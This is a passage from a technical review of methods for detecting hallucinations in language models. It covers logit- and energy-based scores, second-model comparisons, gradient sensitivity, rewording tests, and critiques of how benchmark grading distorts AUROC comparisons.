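Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, compared raw logits directly with probabilities. Their task was not hallucination detection. For each of 1,323 scientific papers, a model read the background and the research question, followed by one of 16 candidate hypotheses. One candidate was the hypothesis the paper had actually pursued. The researchers scored every candidate in two ways and ranked them:

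normalised score = average of −ln p over the tokens of the hypothesis

raw score = average of −logit over the same tokens

The two scores differ only by the average log-partition term, so any difference in their results must come from that term. The table shows how often the actual hypothesis came first, which would happen 6.25% of the time by guessing.

| Model | Normalised score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
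| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8% | 24.9% |
| Phi-4 | 32.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| All seven models | 33.1% | 32.8% |

Overall, the two scores tie, but the log-partition term helps three models considerably and harms three others. Rajwal and colleagues describe the results for Phi-4 and Gemma 4 as roughly comparable, although the drops of about 8 percentage points are well outside the margins of error. As they point out, the 53.1% for the smallest Llama model is the best of 14 results, so it probably overstates how well the raw score performs.

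They suspect that Gemma 2 does badly because soft-capping compresses its logits, and that Gemma 4 does better because it does not use the same capping. The second explanation is doubtful because Kadav and colleagues treated Gemma 4 as soft-capped in their work on compression. Soft-capping also wouldn't explain Phi-4's drop unless Phi-4 uses it too.

All seven models ranked the actual hypothesis first for 167 papers with the normalised score, but for only three with the raw score. Part of this gap is due to Gemma 2, which got only about 179 papers right with the raw score, but the other models must also have got different papers right from one another. If the level of the logits reflected something like scientific plausibility, the models should have agreed more.

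In one respect, this task should be easier for raw logits than hallucination detection. All 16 candidates follow the same background and question, so any part of the logit level that depends only on these is the same for every candidate. A hallucination detector compares answers to different questions, where that part can vary. The actual hypotheses may also be better written than the alternatives, and either score could reflect this. The alternatives are texts the researchers supplied, not the models' own errors.

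### How the scores differ

These scores share the word "energy" but use different inputs and need different amounts of computation.

| Score | Answers the model generates | What it scores | Clustering | Source of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Energy | Several | Whole answers, grouped by meaning | Yes | Raw logits |
| Spilled energy | 1 | Exact answer tokens, across two steps | No | Raw logits |
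| Marginal energy | 1 | Exact answer tokens, at one step | No | Log-partition term |
| HalluField | About 150 | Whole answers, across temperatures | No | Probabilities |
| Raw score for hypotheses | None | A supplied text, in one pass | No | Raw logits |

Scores that use a single answer need much less compute, though spilled and marginal energy also need a way to find the answer tokens. Single-answer scores can show which token looks suspect, which a score for a whole cluster can't. But they do not measure agreement between answers. Suppose a model gives 1871 once and would give other years in the next nine samples. Spilled energy can reflect this only through the logits of the first answer, while the Semantic Energy of Ma and colleagues also takes into account that the other nine answers disagree with it.

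## 2026: A second model, gradients and rewording

Semantic entropy and energy scores both use one model's output for one prompt. If that output looks the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, a detector needs other information. In 2026, researchers tried using a second model's probabilities, gradients with respect to the original model's weights, and answers to reworded questions.

### Comparing a model with a stronger one

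*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studies long answers, where one false claim may lead to others. At each position, the method compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a larger model, called the oracle. The oracle is usually from the same model family, such as Qwen3 14B for the smaller Qwen3 models. It is still a language model, so it can be wrong too.

gap for a token = ln p(token) in the model − ln p(token) in the second model

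The gap is positive if the model rates the token more highly than the second model does. Averages over the possible tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities, split the squared gap into two parts:

average squared gap = (mean gap)² + variance of the gap

The mean gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". Its square root, the spread, is easier to compare with the mean. Suppose that the only candidates for the minor painter's birth year are 1874, which is right, and 1871:

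| Model's probability for 1871 | Second model's probability for 1871 | Model's token entropy | Mean gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The paper is mostly about the state in the first row, where the model is fairly confident and the mean gap is small but the spread is large. In this state, the model usually gives the right year, but one draw in twenty produces a year to which the second model assigns almost no probability.

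The second row is an example of a self-consistent error, which a model repeats every time. The mean gap is large enough to reveal the error, but the spread is modest because a model that is nearly certain of one token has almost no other candidates to disagree about. The mean gap is therefore more useful for these errors, although the paper presents the spread as what existing detectors miss. In the third row, both models are wrong, and neither the mean gap nor the spread reveals the error.

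Chakrabarti also argues that none of the variance can be calculated from the model alone, but part of it can. The variance of a difference includes the variance of each term, and anyone with the model's probabilities can calculate the variance of ln p under them. In the first row, the variance of ln p is 0.41 and the variance of the gap is 0.75. Calculating the rest of the gap's variance requires the second model.

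### False claims that follow false claims

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters and prompts on 401 topics. Claude split the answers into claims and checked each one using web search. In answers that contained both true and false claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was false 29% of the time after a true claim and 50% after a false one. For the smallest model, the figures were 74% and 80%.

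The ratio of the two rates rises with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71, which Chakrabarti takes as evidence that mistakes compound faster in bigger models. But the smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because 74% of its claims that followed a true one were false. The difference between the two rates is 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 or 21 for the other three, so it hardly changes above 1.7 billion parameters.

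The paper's title is based on a similar ratio, the relative rise in false claims from the start of an answer to its end. On the same prompts, this rise was 153% for Qwen3 32B and 14% for Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model was still far more reliable throughout, as its rate of false claims rose from 11% to about 28%, while the smaller model's rose from 63% to about 72%.

False claims can also cluster without causing one another, for example when an answer reaches an obscure part of its subject. An intervention gives better evidence of a causal link. At positions where the two models diverged strongly, the software reshaped the model's probabilities to reduce the spread while keeping the mean gap fixed. For Qwen3 8B, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell from 35% to 13%. Across six models from three families, the relative reduction ranged from 35% to 74%. These are best-case figures,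 because the intervention uses the second model during writing and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model afterwards.

The proposed explanation is that a model's confidence soon recovers after a false claim, while the risk persists. Token entropy jumps at the first false claim, and half of the jump is gone within one token, while the spread takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall by half. The spread doesn't stay high for the rest of the answer, though. In the smallest model, it settles at its earlier level of 1.59, while entropy settles at 1.46, up from 1.01 before the error. In all four models, entropy stays proportionally further above its earlier level than the spread does.

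### Semantic entropy on later false claims

To test semantic entropy, Chakrabarti compared each false claim with 25 answers to the same prompt. An entailment model sorted the answers by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score is the entropy over these three groups, so it can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10.

| Qwen3 model | Entropy, first false claim | Entropy, false claims that follow | Number of first claims | Number that follow |
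|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones, although a run can have only one first claim and any number of later ones.

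The test scored no true claims, so it gives neither a detection rate nor an AUROC. If true claims late in an answer had an average entropy of 0.05, semantic entropy could still separate them from false ones with an average of 0.17, but it probably couldn't if both averaged 0.17. Chakrabarti acknowledges that the paper does not compare how well detectors perform.

The results also don't show that the model becomes more confident after its own mistake, because the 25 answers start from the prompt and don't contain the earlier false claim. Testing that explanation would require keeping the answer up to and including the false claim and sampling new continuations.

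The low scores may have a simpler explanation. Later claims are often details that other answers never mention. If none of the 25 answers mentions a claim, all 25 fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all 25 supported the claim. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem in their biography procedure by asking the model about each claim directly.

### How well a second model detects errors

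The paper's only detection figure comes from the gap for the token the model chose. A statistical model sorted the tokens of each answer into three states according to this gap. Tokens in false claims were in the highest-gap state 42% to 46% of the time, compared with 25% to 27% for tokens in true claims. This gives an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for single tokens. The paper does not report how well token entropy alone performs on the same tokens.

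*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores one model's answer by a second model's perplexity on it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had a higher AUROC than the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models. On TriviaQA, a related score based on the second model's uncertainty did best.

Both methods need token probabilities from the second model, and the gap also needs them from the first. The spread requires probabilities for many candidates at each position, which commercial APIs don't usually return. Comparing tokens is simplest if the two models share a vocabulary. Chakrabarti also tried DeepSeek-V3 as the second model for Qwen3, which required translating between vocabularies. Entropy still fell fastest after an error, but the mean gap and the spread now fell at about the same speed as each other.

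The second model only has to process the answer once, as with the cross-model probe of Tan and colleagues. But anyone who can run a stronger model could instead use it to answer the question.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) samples answers from a small group of open models of similar size, so it does not need a stronger model. It then checks whether the answers differ in meaning between models. This can expose an error that one model repeats, as long as the others answer differently.

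### When both models are wrong

Comparing models cannot reveal an error they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong option in multiple-choice tests. Random choices among three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the models matched substantially more often. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so it may grow as models improve.

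Two tests from 2026 also found that different models share wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 significantly more often than expected by chance, but the excess was not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7. The models gave most of the shared wrong answers consistently.

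Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models make the same errors, because they give every model the same tempting wrong options. On open questions, the two models that Tan and colleagues compared shared few self-consistent errors. A second model is probably most likely to miss widespread misconceptions, since different developers train their models on much of the same text.

### Gradient sensitivity

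In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) use Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS) to look for a signal inside a single model. They use the term "stubborn hallucinations" for wrong answers that a model gives confidently and consistently, which are much the same as self-consistent errors.

The method uses the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. The loss is −ln p, as in training, but here p is the probability of the model's own answer, so the method doesn't require the correct answer.

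1. The model answers the question at a temperature of 0.1.
2. A small separate model finds the main name in the answer, so that words like "was directed by" don't affect the score.
3. The software computes the gradient of the loss on that name for the weights in the model's last block of layers.
4. It adds random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the question's tokens, and computes the gradient again for the same answer.
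5. It combines the size of the first gradient with the change in direction.

EPGS = size of the original gradient × (1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the original gradient has a size of 2 and the similarity is 0.4, the score is 1.2. If the size is 0.2 and the similarity is still 0.4, the score is 0.12.

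### Flat facts and sharp errors

Liew and colleagues picture the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights. They suggest that a model learns a true fact from many contexts, so many weights support it and it sits in a wide, flat valley. They expect a stubborn error to come from memorising rare or noisy text and to sit in a narrow, steep valley. The loss can be equally low at the bottom of both, but a small change to the weights raises it much more in the narrow valley.

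They tested this on Llama 3 8B with 50 right and 50 wrong answers to TriviaQA questions, all of which the model had given consistently and with a probability above 80%. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which describes how much the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. This eigenvalue was on average 2.5 times as large for the wrong answers, and its correlation with EPGS was 0.855.

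However, sharpness depends on the answer's probability. With only two possible tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to the gap between their logits is p × (1 − p). That is 0.0099 for p = 0.99 and 0.0244 for p = 0.975, again a factor of about 2.5. A small difference in confidence between the right and wrong answers could therefore produce much of the difference in sharpness. Matching each wrong answer with a right one of equal probability would rule this out, whereas requiring a probability above 80% doesn't.

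### Does the gradient vanish at the answer?

The theoretical argument for EPGS assumes that the gradient is zero at the model's answer. If so, any gradient that appears after adding noise comes from the curvature of the loss, and a larger gradient means a sharper minimum.

This assumption conflicts with the score, which multiplies by the original gradient. If that gradient were zero, EPGS would be zero for every answer, right or wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about what a large original gradient means. It associates non-zero gradients with low-confidence errors in its hypothesis, but attributes large gradients to stubborn errors too when it explains the score.

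There is no reason to expect a zero gradient anyway, because training aims to minimize the average loss over a huge amount of text, not the loss on each answer. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the chosen token's probability. With the Canberra probabilities of 0.981, 0.018 and 0.001, the gradient is (−0.019, 0.018, 0.001) and its size is 0.026. At temperature 2, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.858 and the size is 0.185, about seven times as large.

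The gradient for the last block depends on this list as well as on the model's activations, so the first factor in EPGS contains information about confidence, which the method was supposed to go beyond. Liew and colleagues don't test the two factors separately or compare EPGS with the probability of the extracted name. Unlike EPGS, their length-normalised entropy baseline doesn't focus on the name. EPGS loses up to 0.08 in AUROC without this focus.

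One of their results does suggest that EPGS measures more than confidence. When they took gradients from the output layer, which turns activations into logits, the AUROC was much lower, for example 0.58 instead of 0.76 for LLaMA 2 7B on TriviaQA. Gradients at that layer also shrink as the model becomes more certain, so the AUROC should have dropped less if EPGS only tracked confidence.

### How local is the noise?

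The argument also requires the noise to be small, because large noise reveals little about local curvature. With the default setting, the noise was about 8 times as large as the embeddings for LLaMA 2 7B, 14 times for Llama 3 8B and 47 times for Mistral 7B. Noise that large probably obscures most of the question, so the method may be comparing the gradient for an answer to the question with the gradient for the same answer to something like gibberish. That comparison could still be useful, but it doesn't measure local curvature.

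Liew and colleagues say that varying the noise level by a factor of 1,000 changes AUROC by less than 2%. This is roughly true for Llama 3, but for LLaMA 2 on SQuAD, AUROC ranges from 0.69 to 0.80 and is lowest at the default noise level.

They also replaced the noise with changes to the prompt. For both Llama models, an empty prompt gave an average AUROC within 0.01 of the average with noise. The six AUROCs reported for another prompt, "Please answer this:", match those for the noise to four decimal places. Two different perturbations would almost never match this closely, so part of the comparison may be a copying error.

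### Results on confident errors

To isolate confident errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question at temperature 1 and kept the questions whose answers largely agreed. The table shows the AUROCs on these questions.

| Model and dataset | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.698 |
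| LLaMA 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.622 | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.737 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.602 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.582 | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.664 | 0.592 | 0.580 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.536 | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

EPGS scores highest in every row, averaging 0.73 against 0.65 for discrete semantic entropy. But discrete semantic entropy should score exactly 0.5 if all the answers to each question share one meaning. Its score of 0.76 in the last row means that some questions had answers that disagreed. The test set is therefore easier than a set of single-cluster cases, and the EPGS figures can't be compared directly with the 0.63 that Semantic Energy averaged on those.

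The grading is another weakness. An answer counted as right if it was similar enough to the reference by BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings. Such a measure can rate two different years as very similar. On the full datasets, EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset with this grading, but in only six when answers had to share words with the reference. The paper reports the test on confident errors only with BERTScore grading. The references can also be wrong. One printed example lists "elementary school education certificate" as the correct answer for the certificate received after graduating from high school.

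*Grad Detect* (2026) averages gradients over labelled examples of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, then compares new answers with these averages. It beat confidence-based methods by 3 to 8 percentage points, but it needs labelled data.

EPGS requires the model's weights, so users of commercial models can't run it. In the timing test, it took a little more than twice as long as the entropy methods and used about 1.6 to 3.5 gigabytes of extra memory. It also depends on finding a name to score, so it is poorly suited to reasoning or code.

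Liew and colleagues warn that EPGS may flag rare but true facts, such as the minor painter's correct birth year, because a model may have memorised them from very little text. By the same reasoning, EPGS should miss misconceptions that the model has read in many contexts, because these would sit in flat valleys just like facts. EPGS reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70 on TruthfulQA, so it does seem to catch some of them.

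### Two meanings of confabulation

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, ask whether a wrong answer survives when someone puts the question differently. Gal also co-wrote both of the original papers on semantic entropy, but here "confabulation" has a different meaning. The new paper sorts questions that a model gets wrong into three groups:

- **Semantic illusion:** the model gives the right answer under at least one rewording, instruction or sampling setting.
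- **Expressed uncertainty:** it never gives the right answer, but expresses doubt at least once.
- **Confabulation:** it never gives the right answer and never expresses doubt.

In this sense, a wrong answer can be a confabulation whether it changes or stays the same. The table compares the two uses of the term for the painter born in 1874, assuming the model never expresses doubt.

| Model's answers | In Farquhar and colleagues' sense | In Kim and colleagues' sense |
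|---|---|---|
| 1871 every time, under every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| 1871, 1869 or 1880 at random, never 1874 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| 1871 or 1874 at random | Confabulation, when the answer is 1871 | Semantic illusion |

"Persistent error" is a clearer name for what Kim and colleagues call a confabulation, and "correctable error" is a clearer name for what they call a semantic illusion. A self-consistent error can be of either kind, and the correctable ones are much like the CHOKE errors that Simhi and colleagues describe.

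### What rewording reveals

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They used 30 rewordings of each question, three instructions to answer briefly and five sampling settings, for 450 combinations per question. In a second version, they also invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Labels based on ten rewordings mostly agreed with those based on all 30.

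With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were correctable, 36% were persistent and 2% came with expressed doubt. Adding the "I don't know" instruction cut the persistent share to 4% and raised the share with expressed doubt to 32%. So with the instruction, the model expressed doubt at least once for most of the errors that had been persistent. The paper doesn't report how often the model would also express doubt on questions it had answered correctly, and without that figure we can't tell whether the doubt is a useful warning sign.

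Kim and colleagues treat a right answer under at least one wording as evidence that the model has access to the knowledge. They checked that the rewordings did not give away the answer, but some of the right answers may still be lucky guesses. If a model has an independent 5% chance of guessing the right year on each try, it has a 40% chance of guessing it at least once in 10 tries and a 79% chance in 30.

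Even among questions with correctable errors, half got a right answer on at most 17% of the rewordings with Gemma, and 13% with Llama. A majority vote over rewordings would therefore usually fail to pick the right answer. Rewording can show that an answer is unstable, but someone who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell which version to believe.

### Existing detectors on persistent errors

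Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each one only the original question. The table shows the average share of errors that the seven methods relying on uncertainty missed.

| Kind of error | Missed, labels without "I don't know" | Missed, labels with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Correctable | 35.6% | 35.9% |
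| Expressed doubt | 22.9% | 30.8% |

Without the extra instruction, the detectors missed persistent and correctable errors about equally often. With it, they missed half of the persistent errors, but these were the 4% on which the model never admitted doubt. The methods also varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points.

These figures measure only recall, so a method that flagged every answer would score perfectly. The paper doesn't report how many right answers each method flagged. It also didn't test semantic entropy; the closest method it tested was SelfCheckGPT, which, like semantic entropy, looks for disagreement between sampled answers.

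The third row includes questions on which the model expressed doubt under any of the tested conditions, even if its answer to the original question was confident and wrong. Kim and colleagues don't count these cases as hallucinations and regard flagging them as a failure. But a user who saw only a confident, wrong answer to the original question would want the detector to flag it.

Methods that read internal activations detected persistent errors better than other uncertainty methods did, which fits Tan and colleagues' results with probes. Methods that look for doubt in the answer's wording did worst. The gap was much clearer for corrections, where the uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the correctable errors they detected but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

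Labelling an error as correctable or persistent requires the right answer, so the procedure can be used to study errors but not to detect them. A detector based on the same idea could ask the model ten versions of a question and flag disagreement or doubt. It would need only the text of the answers and about as much computation as semantic entropy, plus the work of writing the rewordings. The paper does not test such a detector, which would still miss wrong answers that the model gives confidently under every wording. It is unclear how common these answers are, because the labels don't record whether the wrong answer stayed the same.

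## 2025 to 2026: How far the detection scores can be trusted

A detector's AUROC depends partly on how researchers grade the answers and which questions and models they choose. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested the effect of changing these choices. Many scores fell, and the ranking of the detectors often changed.

### Grading by shared words

Many detection papers grade answers with ROUGE-L, the measure of shared words that SNNE uses to compare samples. An answer counts as right if its score against the reference answer reaches a threshold, often 0.3. This penalises long answers. If the reference is the single word "1874", a right answer of n words scores 2 / (n + 1). "He was born in 1874" scores 0.33 and passes, while "The painter was born in the year 1874" scores 0.22 and counts as wrong. Some wrong answers also pass. The answer "12 March 1871" scores 0.67 against the reference "12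 March 1874".

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) graded the same answers twice, once using ROUGE-L with the threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer was factually right. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open. The table shows the average AUROC over the three datasets for four of the six detectors. EigenScore measures how much a model's activations vary across several answers.

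| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, GPT-4o mini | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Perplexity had the largest drop, from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on NQ-Open. The paper gives this as 45.9%, which is the drop divided by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score.

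In this comparison, semantic entropy ranked third of six on Llama and second on Mistral with ROUGE-L grading. It ranked first on both with GPT-4o mini as the grader.

Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 40% of the "wrong" marks from ROUGE-L, compared with 74% of those from GPT-4o mini. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary answers.

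Showing the model five solved examples before each question reduced the problem, probably because the answers then had the same format as the references. On Mistral, the gap between the two graders shrank from 0.070 to 0.018 for semantic entropy but was still 0.16 for perplexity.

Janiak and colleagues report similar weaknesses in other automatic measures, including some based on embeddings. These weaknesses add to the doubts about SNNE's small lead over semantic entropy and about the EPGS results for confident errors. The 2024 Nature results don't have this problem, because GPT-4 graded the answers.

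### How a shared error raises AUROC

Grading mistakes unrelated to a detector's scores make the detector look worse than it is. If a tenth of the answers marked wrong are really right, and a tenth of those marked right are really wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74.

Mistakes can have the opposite effect if they depend on something that also influences the detector. Take a useless detector that scores each answer by its number of words, and a grader that marks every answer of six or more words as wrong:

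| Words in the answer (detector's score) | Truth | Grader's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |
| 8 | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | right | right |

The detector orders four of eight pairs correctly when scored against the truth, for an AUROC of 0.50. Scoring it against the grader's marks instead raises this to seven of eight pairs, for an AUROC of 0.88.

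Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, call this a mutual bias and prove that it systematically distorts the ranking of detectors. They tested seven grading methods with eight uncertainty scores, four models and four datasets, and found that answer length distorted the results. Language models used as graders were the least biased by length.

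Semantic entropy tends to rise with answer length, so a right answer can get both a high entropy and a "wrong" mark because it is long. Janiak and colleagues found that simple statistics on answer length, such as the mean and standard deviation, could match or beat semantic entropy.

It is unclear whether this bias affects the published results for Semantic Energy, since Ma and colleagues do not state how they graded the answers.

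### Datasets that supply the answer

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, running all of them on Llama 3.3 70B and a few on 11 other models. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A detector that uses the model's activations can then score well by picking up differences in wording, even if it detects nothing about the model's uncertainty.

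To measure how well wording alone distinguishes hallucinated answers from reference answers, the researchers built a control that compares the words of the two and uses nothing from the model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. But the control uses the reference answer, which a real detector does not have, so its high scores don't prove that other detectors rely on wording.

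Better evidence comes from a test of DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same kind of question.

The prompts in the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, do not contain the true answer. RAGTruth tests whether answers are faithful to supplied passages, and HaluBench covers questions from several fields. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B on these two datasets and on TruthfulQA, whose wording gave away the least among the four datasets.

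| Method | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy probe, existing method | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy probe, own version | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Average log-probability | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Text-only control | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

The two methods that held up best, SAPLMA and DRIFT, are both probes trained on answers marked right or wrong. SAPLMA, from 2023, uses one layer's activations at the last token. DRIFT averages the activations over the whole answer at four layers and measures how they change between layers. A version of DRIFT without this measurement did about as well, so it seems to add little. Both probes averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models, and about 250 marked answers were enough to bring them close to their best scores on TruthfulQA.

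However, wording may explain part of the probes' success on HaluBench. The paper's results table lists a score of 0.77 for the text-only control on that benchmark, but one of its figures shows about 0.50. If 0.77 is correct, the probes score only 0.14 higher than the control.

DRIFT also transferred poorly between datasets. After training on TruthfulQA, it scored 0.59 on HaluBench, and after training on RAGTruth it scored 0.31.

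Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested only probes trained to predict semantic entropy, so their results are weak evidence about semantic entropy itself. According to their appendix, all text generation ran at temperature zero. Ten samples for the same prompt would then be practically identical, and the probes would have had no differences in entropy to learn from. Some runs may have used a higher temperature, however, since a score based on variation between samples reached 0.82 on HaluBench.

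### Semantic entropy by type of task

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that RAGTruth is an unsolved benchmark and say every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39. A later benchmark suggests another explanation for the low scores.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including RAGTruth. Each model wrote its own answers, and GPT-4o mini graded them. SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on RAGTruth, far above the 0.46 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported. RAGTruth's human labels are for answers written by models that predate Llama 3.3, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu were apparently testing whether one model's activations reveal another model's errors, which is a different task. The two studies also used different models, so the difference in task may not explain the whole gap.

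The next table shows AUROCs from Li and colleagues, averaged over two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The tool-use row covers only the Llama models because there is no semantic entropy result for the Qwen3 models.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
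| Summarisation | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Science problems | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Writing code | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on six of the eight types of task and about equally well on the other two, even though it uses extra samples. These results are averages across models, and scores for individual models varied widely. On the multilingual questions, semantic entropy's score ranged from 0.52 for Qwen3 8B to 0.76 for Llama 3.2 3B.

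Li and colleagues' score of 0.62 for semantic entropy on question answering is well below the 0.71 to 0.76 that Janiak and colleagues measured with a similar grader. Several differences could contribute. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, and they excluded the least likely tokens from sampling, which reduces the variation the method relies on. Their question-answering average also includes multiple-choice questions and TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy's low score in mathematics fits the near-chance results that Villani and colleagues found on GSM8K.

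None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the researchers' main table is below 0.5, although many are close to it. Chance alone should have put some below 0.5, so the researchers may have reversed a detector's scores whenever it ranked answers the wrong way round. That would hide cases in which wrong answers had lower entropy than right ones, a pattern Tan and colleagues found for self-consistent errors.

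### Does a ranking carry over to another model?

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared four detectors on two models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, using 200 TriviaQA questions and five samples per question. The lexical baseline measures how many words an answer shares with the other samples, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether the samples contradict the answer.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
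|---|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token probability margin | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

Semantic entropy ranked last among the detectors on Llama and first on Qwen. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.80, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Mittal and Mittal conclude that detector rankings do not transfer between models.

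This is weak evidence, because Llama gave only 12 right answers and Qwen only five. Moving one of Qwen's five right answers from the safest place in the ranking to the middle would lower the AUROC by 0.10, yet all four Qwen scores lie within 0.04 of each other. The 95% confidence interval for semantic entropy on Llama runs from 0.50 to 0.86. Two random orderings of four detectors would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

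The models' accuracies, 6% and 2.5%, are suspiciously low. The much older OPT model with 30 billion parameters got 50.6% of TriviaQA questions right in 2023. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, but the grader, which compared words, may also have marked many right answers wrong. If so, the grades and the lexical baseline's scores would both depend on how answers were worded, which could have helped the baseline.

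On TruthfulQA, another word-based grader seems to have been too lenient. It marked about 60% of answers right, although similar models usually get less than 30% right. All detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59. Mittal and Mittal attribute these low scores to the grader alone, but semantic entropy also scored just 0.58 on TruthfulQA in *The Confidence Manifold*, so better grading might not have raised the scores much.

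### Languages with less training data

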